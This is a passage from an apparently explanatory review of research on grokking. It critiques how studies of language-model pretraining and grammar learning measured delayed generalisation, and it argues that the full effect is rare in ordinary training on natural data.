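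The grouping creates much of that shape. If researchers group the questions that a model begins to answer reliably at the seventh checkpoint, accuracy on that group has to reach its final level then, whatever the cause. The flat loss has the same problem, because the researchers chose passages whose loss had settled. But the order of the two events in each pair is still informative.

The measure of memorisation is also doubtful, because in a single pass a model can have a low, stable loss on a passage it has not yet read. Li and colleagues accept that earlier work might have called this generalisation. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* adds that fine-tuning before each test makes it unclear whether the improvement comes from pretraining.

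Their finding about the model's internals depends less on whether the effect is called "grokking". After the loss settled, similar passages followed more similar routes through the sub-networks, and differences between routes correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98. But these correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, and two quantities that both drift steadily will correlate strongly over so few points.

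The grammar study has a clearer comparison, between test items with familiar and unfamiliar key phrases. Its researchers trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps. A key phrase, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches", counted as familiar only if it had appeared word for word in that text. The 60-million-parameter models typically reached 80% accuracy at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones 100 to 900 steps earlier on items with a familiar phrase than on the others.

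This is a real lag in learning, but it differs from grokking in several ways. The models had not memorised the test sentences, and 80% accuracy on one group falls short of the near-perfect training accuracy in the original experiments. As the researchers point out, a model could also have seen the same grammatical rule in other phrases. Phrases that occur in web text probably also contain more common words, which the model may have learned sooner. The researchers' random reassignment of items shows that group size does not explain the lag, but it cannot rule out an effect of word frequency.

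Selection matters here too. The researchers began with 67 sets of grammar items and excluded 19 that the model learned too early and 27 on which it never reached 80%. Further requirements left six. Five of those had a significant lag in at least two training runs, and the researchers also reported the sixth, which had none. Five out of six is therefore a fair result for grammar on which they could measure a lag, but it doesn't estimate how common lags are across grammar in general.

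A shortage of new text could make the original pattern more relevant to large models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers are running out of high-quality human writing, and that training much longer on the same data might take a model from memorising to understanding. Repeating data would at least allow a gap between training and held-out performance. But this is an extrapolation from small algorithmic tasks, and the GPT-3 experiment shows that even 60 passes can have serious drawbacks.

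### Rare and real

None of these searches found the full original pattern in ordinary training on natural data. The delays on digits, reviews and molecules occurred only with enlarged starting weights, except possibly in Golechha's report. Robustness that appears late in training does occur with standard starting weights, but it is a different effect. The clearest example in a language task used invented facts and more than a thousand passes through the data.

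This does not count against the reality of grokking. Researchers have established that it occurs on operation tables, and its absence from a photograph classifier doesn't change that. The main explanations also predict that grokking will be rare in practice, because ample data, moderate starting weights and a single pass through the text are all common, and each should shorten the delay before generalization or prevent it.

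The rarity of grokking does count against broad claims about it, such as that deep networks always grok or that a model stuck at poor accuracy usually just needs more time. It also supports Jeffares and van der Schaar on grokking's practical importance, at least where data are plentiful. He et al. strengthen their case, since a developer who can add suitable examples has little reason to wait for grokking. But where examples of a rule are scarce and expensive, a long run may be the only way for a model to learn it.

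How rare grokking is remains uncertain, because people usually stop training too early to see a late recovery.
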